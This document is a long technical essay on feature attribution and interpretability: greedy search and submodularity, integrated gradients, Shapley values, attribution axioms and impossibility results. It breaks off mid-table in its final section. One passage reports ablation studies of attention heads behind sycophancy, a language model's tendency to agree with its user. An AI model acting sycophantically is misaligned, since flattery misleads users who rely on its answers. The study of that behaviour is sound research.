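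A physics network provides a clear counterexample. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested all 15 pairs among six attention heads in a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from collisions. For one pair, ablating each head separately lowered the network's score by amounts that add up to 2.244, but ablating both lowered it by only 0.732. At least one head must therefore lower the score by 1.122 or more when removed alone, and removing the other head as well undoes part of that damage, so the score is not monotone. Starting from the network without either head, restoring both gains 0.732, while the two separate restorations add up to a loss of 0.78. That gives a submodularity ratio of about −1.07. The study calls this pattern redundancy, but if the heads were true backups for each other, removing either one alone would do little damage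 and removing both would do much more.

The same confusion affects a larger study, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), which ablated features in groups of three in a model trained on data from individual cells. Of 5,000 combined effects measured, 94.1 per cent were smaller than the sum of the separate effects and only 0.14 per cent were larger. The study concludes that the model contains no gates that need several features at once. But such gates would produce this same pattern, because removing any one input does as much damage as removing them all.

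In language models, whether heads are redundant or complementary can depend on how many are removed together. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Ablating the top six heads together did only 17 to 24 per cent of the damage expected from the sum of their separate effects. For the top ten, the figure was 96 per cent for one mode of sycophancy and between 127 and 148 per cent for two others.

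The results of these tests also depend on the scale of measurement. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that combine images and text, using images that contradict what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads flipped some answers, and for 85.5 per cent of these, ablating any one head alone was not enough. In PaliGemma 3B the share was 35.3 per cent. Measured by flipped answers, the damage grows steeply as more heads are removed. But ablating single heads also shifted the margin between the two answers by 0.2 to 1.7 points, and effects that simply add up will look like growing returns if the answer flips only when their sum crosses a threshold.

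Measuring returns in probabilities creates the same effect. Suppose that two image regions each add 2 to a logit, the number that a classifier converts into a probability. From a logit of −4, each region alone raises the probability by 0.10, but both together raise it by 0.48. From a logit of 0, each alone raises it by 0.38, and both together raise it by 0.48. Returns in probability therefore grow in the first case and diminish in the second. A search that maximises a class probability can encounter both patterns even where the regions' contributions to the logit simply add.

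### One counterexample and many confirmations

A single positive interaction refutes submodularity, but confirming it requires checking every pair in every context. That takes 1,792 checks for a pool of eight heads and about 345 quadrillion for an image with 50 regions.

Random sampling cannot confirm the theorem's assumption that no interaction is positive. If 300 random checks find no violation, a researcher can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 1 per cent of all interactions are positive. Suppose that 48 of the 50 regions contribute independently and the other two count only together. One pair in 1,225 then violates the assumption, and 300 random checks would miss it 78 per cent of the time. Greedy search would also select those two regions last, however much they contributed together. Li and colleagues, who also sampled larger sets of up to 24 heads, likewise caution that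 the lowest ratio in their sample is not a lower bound for all heads.

A counterexample to diminishing returns applies only to the score, baseline and inputs tested. Three of the four arrangements in the Pythia audit allow only one prompt for each count, so those violations concern particular prompts, not prompts in general. A counterexample also removes the guarantee for greedy search without showing that the search did badly.

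### Why greedy search can work anyway

Greedy search can end near the optimum even when diminishing returns fails in thousands of places, partly because the proof of the greedy theorem uses that assumption only at the subsets the search passes through, and only for members of the best subset that the search has not yet added. Violations elsewhere don't affect the proof. This doesn't yield a usable guarantee, because checking the relevant places requires knowing the best subset.

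Gu and colleagues offer a more specific account. The conference version of their work, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation*, still assumed a monotone submodular score and claimed nearly 1 − 1/e of the best value. The 2026 version relies instead on the block structure described earlier, which it writes as

F(S) = Φ(blocks that S touches) + R(S).

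Here Φ collects the gains from touching new blocks, and the residual R collects the smaller gains within them. A greedy search would then take one region from each important block before filling in the details. Their assumption that F stays between two straight-line functions of G, which they call alignment, requires constants such that

λ₁G(S) + b₁ ≤ F(S) ≤ λ₂G(S) + b₂ for every subset S.

Gu and colleagues argue for these assumptions but do not measure the block gains, the residual gains or the constants. As the previous section showed, the two-sided score can have the block structure only if every block is a single region. Their closest test examines a consequence of the assumptions, how the number of evaluations grows with the number of regions. When they divided images for Grounding DINO into 50, 64 and 100 regions, PhaseWin's evaluations rose from 537 to 707 and 1,193, while those of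 greedy search rose from 2,549 to 4,133 and 10,100. PhaseWin's evaluations thus grew roughly in proportion to the number of regions. A fixed number of blocks would produce this growth, but PhaseWin's rule for ending a phase early could produce it too. They also cite captioning tests in which the computation PhaseWin needed barely changed between two ways of dividing the image, but those tests used a different model for each division, so they cannot isolate the cause.

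The results on misclassified images count against monotonicity, which the account also needs. Greedy search was run on 2,000 photographs that CLIP ViT-L/14 had misclassified, to find regions that support the true class. The highest probability it reached for that class averaged 0.74. On the full image, another class had a higher probability, so the true class was below 0.5. Since no probability exceeds 1, the average could reach 0.74 only if the peak was above 0.5 for at least 48 per cent of the photographs. In all of those, adding the remaining regions lowered the response. The two-sided score also falls, unless the left-over regions on their own make up the difference.

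Any network satisfies the alignment assumption if the constants are loose enough, so the useful test is how strong a guarantee they give. The guarantee can be calculated exactly for the four-input network. Its two-sided score is modular, so every feature can be its own block with no residual. The constants λ₁ = λ₂ = 2, b₁ = −1 and b₂ = 2 give the tightest bound, which guarantees a response of at least 0.125 for two picks. Greedy search on F finds the best pair, which has a response of 2. The bound is therefore only about 6 per cent of what the search achieves, even though the network satisfies the theorem's structural assumptions.

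Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, use LIMA's greedy search to produce training targets, so that a classifier relies on the same parts of an object after the image is flipped or rotated. They state that they do not assume strict submodularity or rely on an approximation guarantee. Instead, they keep only images that the model classifies correctly and confidently and for which a small set of regions restores the prediction. Anyone can check the last condition by running the network on the selected regions, but meeting it does not show that the set is the best of its size.

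## Completeness and the other attribution axioms

The theorems behind feature attributions guarantee less than the greedy search theorem and assume less about the network. Completeness guarantees only that the attributions add up to the right total, and for integrated gradients it requires little more than that the network's output be continuous.

Completeness is one of several axioms, which in this field are requirements that researchers impose on an attribution method. Each has a short test:

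| Axiom | Test |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Add up the attributions. The total must equal the output minus the output at the baseline. |
| Linearity | Explain two networks separately, then explain their average. The new attributions must be the averages of the old ones. |
| Symmetry | Find two features that the network treats interchangeably and that share one value in the input and one in the baseline. They must get equal attributions. |
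| Dummy | Find a feature that never affects the output. It must get 0. |
| Implementation invariance | Rewrite the network so that it computes the same outputs in another way. No attribution may change. |
| Sensitivity | Choose a baseline that differs from the input in one feature. If the outputs differ, that feature must not get 0. |

The sensitivity axiom is unrelated to stability under small changes of the input.

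The simplest attribution, the slope of the output at the input, fails the sensitivity axiom on the saturating function from before, 1 − ReLU(1 − x). With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 0 although the outputs differ. DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, avoids this by passing differences from the baseline back through the layers. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that it violates implementation invariance instead, using the two networks

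ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)).

The two networks give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), that output is 1. With (0, 0) as the baseline, DeepLIFT's basic rule, Rescale, assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to the two features in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients assign 1.5 and −0.5 in both. Each pair adds up to 1, so a completeness check would not reveal the discrepancy.

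### Why integrated gradients add up

Integrated gradients follow a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. A feature's attribution is the average slope of the output with respect to that feature along the line, multiplied by the distance the feature travels:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The proof of completeness is short.

1. Let g(α) be the network's output at a fraction α of the way along the line, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x).
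2. By the chain rule, the slope g′(α) is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ.
3. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0). Integrating the sum term by term gives the attributions, which therefore add up to f(x) − f(x′).

In the four-input network G, all four features rise together from 0 to 1. Features 1 and 2 each have a slope of 1 during the first half of the line and 0 afterwards, so each gets 0.5. Features 3 and 4 have a slope of 0 during the first half and 2 afterwards, so each gets 1. The total is 3, the network's output.

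### Kinks, jumps and transformers

The proof requires that the output has no jumps and has a slope at almost every point on the line. ReLU networks have kinks, where the slope changes abruptly, but a line normally crosses a kink at a single point, which does not affect an integral. Sundararajan and colleagues require a slope at almost every point of the input space rather than of the line, which is slightly too weak. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x1, x2) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). This function has a kink wherever x1 = x2, so the entire line runs along the kink and the attributions are undefined.

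Such ties can occur in image classifiers. A max-pooling layer passes on the largest of several neighbouring values, and in a patch of uniform colour these can be equal at every point on the line from a black baseline to the image. Software still returns attributions, because it assigns ReLU a slope at 0, usually 0. If a programmer writes the maximum as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, the attributions to x1 and x2 are 0 and 1, but the equivalent formula ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1 makes them 1 and 0. Symmetry and implementation invariance therefore fail. Completeness still holds, because the ReLU's input stays at 0 along the line, so the assumed slope multiplies a change of zero and doesn't affect the total.

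Standard transformers meet the condition too. Their layers consist of sums, products, smooth functions such as softmax, and normalisation, which divides by the spread of a set of values. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, note that combining analytic functions (a class of very smooth functions) in these ways gives another analytic function, as long as no denominator is zero. Normalisation layers add a small constant to keep the denominator above zero. There is nothing halfway between two words, so users integrate over embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. The usual baseline is an all-zero embedding, which Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge is not a valid input.

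The theorem does not hold when a network's output jumps. If the output steps from 0 to 1 halfway along the line, its slope is 0 everywhere else, so every attribution is 0 even though the output changed by 1. Some large transformers route each word to a few of many subnetworks, and their output can jump when the choice of subnetworks changes. Networks that round their internal values also have jumps.

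### The error from a finite number of steps

Software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points, so the attributions add up to slightly more or less than the total. This difference is called the completeness gap. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the gap within 5 per cent, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

Some recent measurements show small gaps with far fewer steps. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) uses a related integral to divide an output among routes through a network. On 1,012 images, 8 steps brought the gap below 1 per cent of the change in output. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applied integrated gradients to models of the Earth system, and 4 steps recovered 99.42 per cent of the change in one temperature prediction. The gap still varied between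 cases, so the paper recommends 8. Language models can need many more steps. For one model, *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 baselines and 2,048 for the other five.

A small completeness gap doesn't prove that each attribution is accurate. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for smooth functions, the gap equals the error in the integral of the total slope. Errors in individual attributions can cancel in that total, so the gap is only a lower bound on the true error, as *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) points out.

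This can happen in the network G if its second ReLU is no longer doubled. Every feature should then get 0.5. With five steps, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, features 1 and 2 get 0.4 each and features 3 and 4 get 0.6 each. The total is exactly 2, as it should be, but every attribution is off by 20 per cent. Such errors show up when the calculation is repeated with more steps. In the 1,012-image study, comparison with a 512-step run showed that at 64 steps the errors in individual contributions were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution.

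### The Shapley value and its uniqueness theorem

The Shapley value works from the set function v instead of slopes. Imagine adding the features in a random order and recording each one's marginal gain. A feature's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders. With N for the set of all d features,

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every subset S of N that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Within any one order the gains add up to v(N) − v(∅), so completeness holds for every set function, even if the network's output jumps. With many features, users have to estimate the average from a sample of orders or subsets, which adds an error of its own.

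Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that, for set functions with v(∅) = 0, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity. Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which starts with simple set functions that equal 1 when every member of some group T of features is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside T get 0 by the dummy axiom, and each member of T gets 1/|T| by symmetry and completeness. Every set function is a weighted sum of these simple ones, so linearity determines the attributions for all the others.

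In this form, the set function of G has contributions of 1 for {1}, 1 for {2}, −1 for {1, 2} and 2 for {3, 4}. Features 1 and 2 therefore each get 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, and features 3 and 4 each get 2/2 = 1. These Shapley values equal the integrated gradients. The two methods had to agree here because G is a sum of two halves, each with interchangeable features, and the axioms then allow only one answer.

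Without that symmetry, integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give all the credit to feature 1, because x1 is smaller than x2 all along the path from the baseline, while the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective". For x1¹⁰⁰ · x2 at (2, 2), the Shapley values again split the credit equally, whereas integrated gradients give feature 1 a share of 100/101. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the equal split naive, because the function multiplies by x1 100 times and by x2 only once.

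### One theorem, several set functions

Shapley's theorem begins with a set function, which depends on what the user puts in place of the missing features. The user can choose a fixed baseline, values drawn from the data independently of the remaining features (independent sampling), or values drawn from the data to match the remaining features (conditional sampling).

Suppose that a network's output is simply x1, and that it also receives a feature x2, which it ignores. In the data, as in an example from *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025), both features are 0 half of the time and 1 the other half, and they always match. For the input (1, 1), the three choices give these results:

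| Replacement for missing features | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline of (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Independent sampling | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Conditional sampling | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Each row satisfies Shapley's axioms and is the only attribution that does so for its set function. (If v(∅) is not 0, one first subtracts it from v.) Under conditional sampling, the feature the network ignores gets as much credit as the one it uses, because knowing x2 reveals x1. The dummy axiom still holds for the set function but not for the network.

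Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe the variety of set-ups as "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". They propose a fixed baseline and prove a separate uniqueness theorem for it. Researchers still disagree about which set-up is best. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues favour independent sampling because conditional sampling confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues object that independent sampling tests the model on combinations that never occur, such as (1, 0) here. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats conditional sampling as the standard, but notes that the distribution it requires is usually unknown, so users must approximate it.

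Shapley values also depend on which output of the model is being explained. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared Shapley values for a model's probability, its log odds and its final yes-or-no decision. The most important feature could differ between these outputs, and even the sign of a feature's contribution could change.

### Corrections to the uniqueness claims for integrated gradients

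Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients are unique, based on two claims that are false as stated. The first is that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. A path method uses the same kind of integral as integrated gradients but may follow another route from the baseline to the input. The second claim is that integrated gradients are the only path method that preserves symmetry.

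The first claim rests on a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about sharing the cost of a joint project. The theorem assumes that higher demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. But a network's output can fall as a feature rises, and attributions can be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues show that without Friedman's restrictions, the four axioms also allow paths that double back.

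A path method can satisfy all four axioms and still give a negative attribution to a feature that can only raise the output. One example uses the function x1 · x2, with (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 1) as the input. The path goes once around the edge of the square, raising x1, raising x2, lowering x1 and lowering x2, and then follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. The loop gives −1 to feature 1 and +1 to feature 2, and the straight line adds 0.5 to each. The attributions are therefore −0.5 and 1.5, which add up to 1, as completeness requires.

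Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that no attribution may be negative if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. The methods that satisfy all the axioms are exactly the averages of attributions along paths that never double back. To prove this for smooth networks, they add a linear function steep enough that the output never falls, apply Friedman's theorem, and then use linearity to subtract the linear function's attributions. They extend the result to ReLU networks, provided that the paths don't run along kinks. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline is one of these averages, taken over all the paths that change one feature at a time.

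The second claim fails because the symmetry axiom covers only features with equal values. In 2021, Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas pointed out that a path can be straight in those cases and bend in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add an axiom requiring attributions to stay the same when a feature's units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among methods that use a single path without doubling back, only integrated gradients satisfies both this axiom and symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove three other uniqueness theorems from different axioms, but they think there is unlikely to be a single best attribution method.

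### Which methods satisfy which axioms

Sarpong and Commey compare more than 20 methods. Seven of their entries show the range:

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Dummy | Implementation invariance | Symmetry | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Guided integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes | conditional | no | yes |
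| DeepLIFT | yes | yes | yes | conditional | yes | yes |
| LRP | yes | conditional | conditional | conditional | no | yes |
| LIME | conditional | yes | conditional | yes | no | yes |
| Slope at the input | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

Guided integrated gradients adapts the path to the network's slopes. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the layers using a chosen rule, and whether it satisfies several of the axioms depends on that rule. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, and satisfies completeness only if it gives those copies the weights used to compute Shapley values.

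Some entries overstate what a method satisfies. Sarpong and Commey say DeepLIFT's implementation invariance depends on the Rescale rule and the architecture, but the pair of networks above violates it even under that rule. Guided integrated gradients cannot be linear in general, because it may follow a different path for the average of two networks than for either network alone. Sundararajan and colleagues also argue that LIME does not guarantee sensitivity, since its altered copies of the input may all fall where the output is constant. Another entry understates what the slope at the input satisfies. The slope satisfies symmetry wherever it exists, because interchangeable features with equal values have equal slopes.

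### Do the axioms force similar answers?

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. Completeness and dummy already fix the attributions of any function that depends on one feature, since that feature must get the whole change in output. Linearity extends this to every linear function. They then split a smooth network f into a straight-line approximation at some point x₀ and a remainder R, which gives

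φ(x, f) = ∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + φ(x, R).

The first term multiplies each feature's slope at x₀ by the change in that feature, and it is the same for every method that satisfies the three axioms. These methods can therefore differ only in how they attribute the remainder. If inputs lie between 0 and 1 and a constant L limits how strongly the attributions respond to changes in the network, the remainder's attribution vector has a length of at most L · d · M / 2, where d is the number of features and M is the network's greatest curvature.

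This bound forces the methods to agree on a nearly linear network. It constrains them little on a strongly curved one, and a kink is the extreme case of curvature. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the argument to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks, but M grows without limit as the smoothed network approaches the real one, so the bound no longer limits how much the methods can differ. In G, the slopes at the input give attributions of 0, 0, 2 and 2, far from the 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1 that integrated gradients gives. Taimeskhanov and Garreau cite earlier studies that found common methods behave alike on deep ReLU networks, but their bound does not explain why.

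Their alternative keeps only linearity. It assigns attributions to functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, then builds up the network as a sum of many such functions. In their two-feature example, a feature's attribution is the network's average output with that feature held at its value and the other varied from 0 to 1. Applied to the first half of G alone, this gives features 1 and 2 an attribution of 1 each, although the output is only 1. That could suit a user who wants to know that either word alone is enough to signal a complaint. But the same rule gives 0.5 to the ignored feature in a network that outputs x1. Other rules for the box functions recover several existing methods, so the user chooses among these rules instead of among axioms.

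### The choice of baseline and path

The assumptions behind completeness largely hold in real networks, apart from those with jumps, and users can measure and shrink the numerical gap. However, completeness constrains only the total credit. How that credit is divided among the features depends on the baseline and path the user chooses, and a complete attribution can give 0 to a feature that affects the network's output.

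In G, a path that raises the features one at a time, in order from feature 1 to feature 4, gives attributions of 1, 0, 0 and 2. The reverse order gives 0, 1, 2 and 0. Both sets add up to 3. If the baseline is (1, 0, 0, 0) instead, the straight line gives 0, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to the smaller change of 2. In the review example, the word "terrible" could therefore get 1, 0.5 or 0 from the same network and the same review, and completeness would hold each time.

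Completeness isn't evidence that the reason for choosing a path is correct. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) chooses a path that follows assumed causal relationships between features. Its completeness proof holds for any differentiable version of those relationships, so the attributions would still satisfy completeness if the assumed causes were wrong.

Baselines cause similar problems in images. Integrated gradients multiply each slope by the distance from the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets 0, even if those pixels show the bird in a photograph of a blackbird. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which replacing a baseline of zeros with the average image could reverse the sign of most attributions for the same network and picture.

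## What complete attributions cannot tell a user

A user who reads an attribution often wants to know what the network would do if a feature changed. A loan applicant may wonder whether a higher income would help, and a hospital may wonder whether its network reacts to watermarks. Two networks can receive identical complete attributions and still respond differently to such changes. Compare the four-input network G with the additive model

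A = 0.5 x1 + 0.5 x2 + x3 + x4.

With every feature at 1 and a baseline of all zeros, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give the attributions 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, for G and for A. Removing a single feature from the full input has these effects:

| Feature removed | Attribution in both models | Fall in G | Fall in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the review example, a user who reads the attributions as effects would expect removing "terrible" to lower the complaint score by 0.5. This is true for A but not for G, where "awful" keeps the score up. The same user would expect removing "not" to lower G's score by half as much as it actually does.

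### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for almost any question about a network's behaviour near an input. They treat the user's task as a choice between two hypotheses about how the output changes when one feature of the input moves by up to a radius δ and the others stay fixed. The null hypothesis specifies one curve for the output, such as a flat line, and the alternative specifies another, such as a rising line. The user sees only the attributions and may apply any rule to them, including a randomised one.

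Two rates measure how good a rule is. One is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis among all the models for which it is true. The other is the lowest probability of rejecting it among all the models for which the alternative is true. A perfect rule has two rates of 1. A rule that ignores the model and rejects 30 per cent of the time has rates of 0.7 and 0.3, and any such guess has rates that add up to 1. The theorem states that for every complete and linear attribution method, and every rule, the two rates add up to at most 1. (Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.)

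The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood of radius δ. If the baseline is the training data, one example with a distant value of the feature is enough.
- The class of possible models is rich. For each curve in question, it contains models that follow the curve inside the neighbourhood and continue in straight pieces outside it.

A small case shows how the proof works. Let the input be x = 1, the baseline 0 and the radius 0.2, and consider three models of a single feature:

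- f₀(x) = 0
- f₊(x) = ReLU(1.25x − 1) − 0.25x
- f₋(x) = −f₊(x).

f₊ equals x − 1 between 0.8 and 1.2, so it rises there while f₋ falls and f₀ stays flat. Below 0.8, f₊ returns linearly to 0 at the baseline. All three models output 0 at both the input and the baseline, so completeness requires each attribution to be 0. If a rule rejects "flat" with probability p when the attribution is 0, it keeps "flat" for f₀ with probability 1 − p and rejects it for f₊ with probability p. The two rates therefore cannot add up to more than 1.

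In general, the proof sets the slope of the outer piece so that the average output over the baseline has the required value. This works for any combination of attribution and local behaviour, and by linearity, adding other features does not change the result. A positive attribution therefore does not imply that raising the feature raises the output.

Neural networks meet the richness assumption, because ReLU networks of sufficient size can represent every continuous piecewise linear function. The negative result therefore applies to them, whereas the theorem for greedy search does not apply to networks that violate its assumptions. Some pixels, such as a black pixel with a black baseline, do not meet the assumption about the baseline, but integrated gradients always assigns them an attribution of 0.

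The comparison of G with A goes slightly further than the construction in the proof. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, a complete and linear attribution with a fixed baseline gives each feature a value equal to the effect of resetting it to its baseline, so a user can at least trust the attribution as the effect of removing the feature. In G, the features interact, so the user can't rely on even that interpretation.

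### Experiments on eight datasets

Trained networks might behave better than a theorem about all possible models suggests, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess endings, protein location and abalone age) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10's small colour photographs). They trained ten networks per dataset and drew 20 test examples. For each feature, they made 20 copies of the example, with that feature's values spread over 10 per cent of its range in either direction, and ran the network on them. For images, they did this for ten randomly chosen pixels.

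The copies showed whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. The experiments then tested how well each attribution method predicted these two answers, using 40 different cut-offs. Integrated gradients and SHAP (the most widely used software for estimating Shapley values) came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The slope at the input, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the slope over randomly altered copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, all the methods were close to random guessing.

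The decision rule explains part of the poor result on the first question. It predicts that raising a feature helps if the attribution exceeds a cut-off. But in a linear model with a positive weight on income and the average as the baseline, an applicant with below-average income gets a negative attribution for income, even though raising it would help. A user can recover the weight by dividing the attribution by the difference between the applicant's income and the baseline. The problem disappears if the baseline is the minimum of each feature, and integrated gradients generally performed better with that baseline. The theorem is not affected because it covers every decision rule. The image results have a different limitation, since a single pixel is much smaller than the regions users usually examine.

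The slope's success on tables makes sense because the question is about small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues also present a proof that the slope always answers such questions in a small enough neighbourhood, while complete and linear methods may not. However, they state the result with one radius for a whole class of models, but their proof uses a different radius for each model. A network can be flat very close to the input and steep just beyond, so a user who doesn't know the network cannot know how far from the input the slope can be trusted.

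### Asking the network directly

The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to change the feature and run the network again. Two runs are enough to tell G from A. To find out whether any change within a range matters, the user can try random values. Suppose that the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, is at most L. The probability that n random trials detect an effect of size ε within a range of length δ is then

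1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, an effect of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, each trial has a 40 per cent chance of success, so five trials detect the effect 92 per cent of the time. If the feature has no effect, the trials never detect one.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, the chance per trial drops to 0.4¹⁰, about 1 in 9,500, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting it over 90 per cent of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs. These calculations assume that the effect peaks well inside the range. If it peaks at a corner, where all ten pixels have changed as far as they can, the chance drops to 0.2¹⁰ and the number of runs rises to about 22 million. But a user who suspects that change can test it with a single run, as when a hospital deletes the watermark and looks at the new prediction.

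### Which models and questions escape

Read strictly, the theorem concerns rules that must work for every model in a rich class, including models that no training run would produce. A user who knows more about the network can do better, as Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge. They note that all the usual methods identify a linear model correctly, and that their theorem does not rule out the possibility that training produces networks with helpful regularities.

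They also tried to show that errors are common on average, using models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. They state that the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of these models. Their proof omits the mean of the baseline, so it is valid only when that mean is 0. The result can fail for other baselines. With n = 2 and a fixed baseline of 0.8, which their conditions allow, the sign is wrong for only about 2 per cent of the models. The experiments are therefore better evidence about typical behaviour than this calculation is.

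Additive models are only a partial exception, since f₊ and f₋ are themselves additive. Their attributions do show the effect of returning a feature to the baseline. Exact Shapley values also show this approximately for nearly additive models. Suppose a network's output is always within ε of an additive model's. With a fixed baseline, the difference between the two outputs can shift each marginal gain by at most 2ε. It can therefore shift a feature's Shapley value, and the effect of returning that feature alone to the baseline, by at most 2ε each, so the two are within 4ε of each other.

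Integrated gradients have no such protection, because they depend on slopes. Adding 0.01 · sin(100(x1 − x2)) to a model never changes its output by more than 0.01. But at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), it raises the attribution of feature 1 by 1 and lowers that of feature 2 by 1. These changes cancel in the total, so completeness holds to within rounding.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extend the negative results to other methods and make the role of prior knowledge explicit. They consider the set of functions the network could be, given what the user already knows and the prediction at one input. An explanation is informative if it narrows this set to a less complex one, where a set's complexity is how well its functions can fit random labels. They prove that the slope is uninformative if the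 user knows only that the network is differentiable, and that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The slope becomes informative for functions with small slopes and low curvature, and SHAP becomes informative for shallow trees. A developer could therefore make an explanation useful by also disclosing a verified limit on the network's complexity.

Under this definition, an explanation can rule out many functions and still count as uninformative if the remaining ones fit random labels equally well. The definition and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues both concern one explanation at one input. With explanations at several inputs, a user could tell f₊ from f₋, because f₊ gets an attribution of −0.1 at x = 0.9 and 0.1 at x = 1.1. Günther and colleagues likewise prove that an explanation can become informative if the developer certifies that it holds throughout a region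 around the input.

Many explanations together are enough to decide whether a feature can be discarded, but the method matters. Scientists often average the size of a feature's Shapley values over a dataset and discard the feature if the average is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can discard a feature the output depends on, even when every value is exactly 0. In the paper's example, the data lie on a ring and the output visibly depends on both coordinates. SHAP normally uses independent sampling, so it also evaluates the function at points off the ring, and suitable outputs at those points can cancel the attributions to one coordinate.

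Bhattacharjee and colleagues' remedy is to compute the attributions on shuffled data. Shuffling each column of the data table separately produces rows with combinations of values that never occurred together. They prove that a feature's Shapley values are 0 on all such combinations exactly when the function does not depend on the feature there. They also prove that a small average on shuffled data justifies discarding the feature, even if KernelSHAP, the standard estimation algorithm, approximates the Shapley values badly. Because the result covers average effects, it would not rule out a feature having a large effect at a rare value. Shuffling pixels separately would also break up a watermark, which limits the method's use for the hospital.

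*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable across retraining and complete all at once. Complete here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, and does not refer to the sum of the attributions. The proof assumes only that there are equally good models that rely on different features. If income and spending carry the same information, for example, one training run may produce a model that relies on income and another a model that relies on spending. A ranking faithful to each model must then change between runs, while a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models. If a method declines to order the two features, its ranking is incomplete.

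### Irrelevant features with high Shapley values

Another line of criticism compares Shapley values with logic. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever the others are. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two features:

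| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
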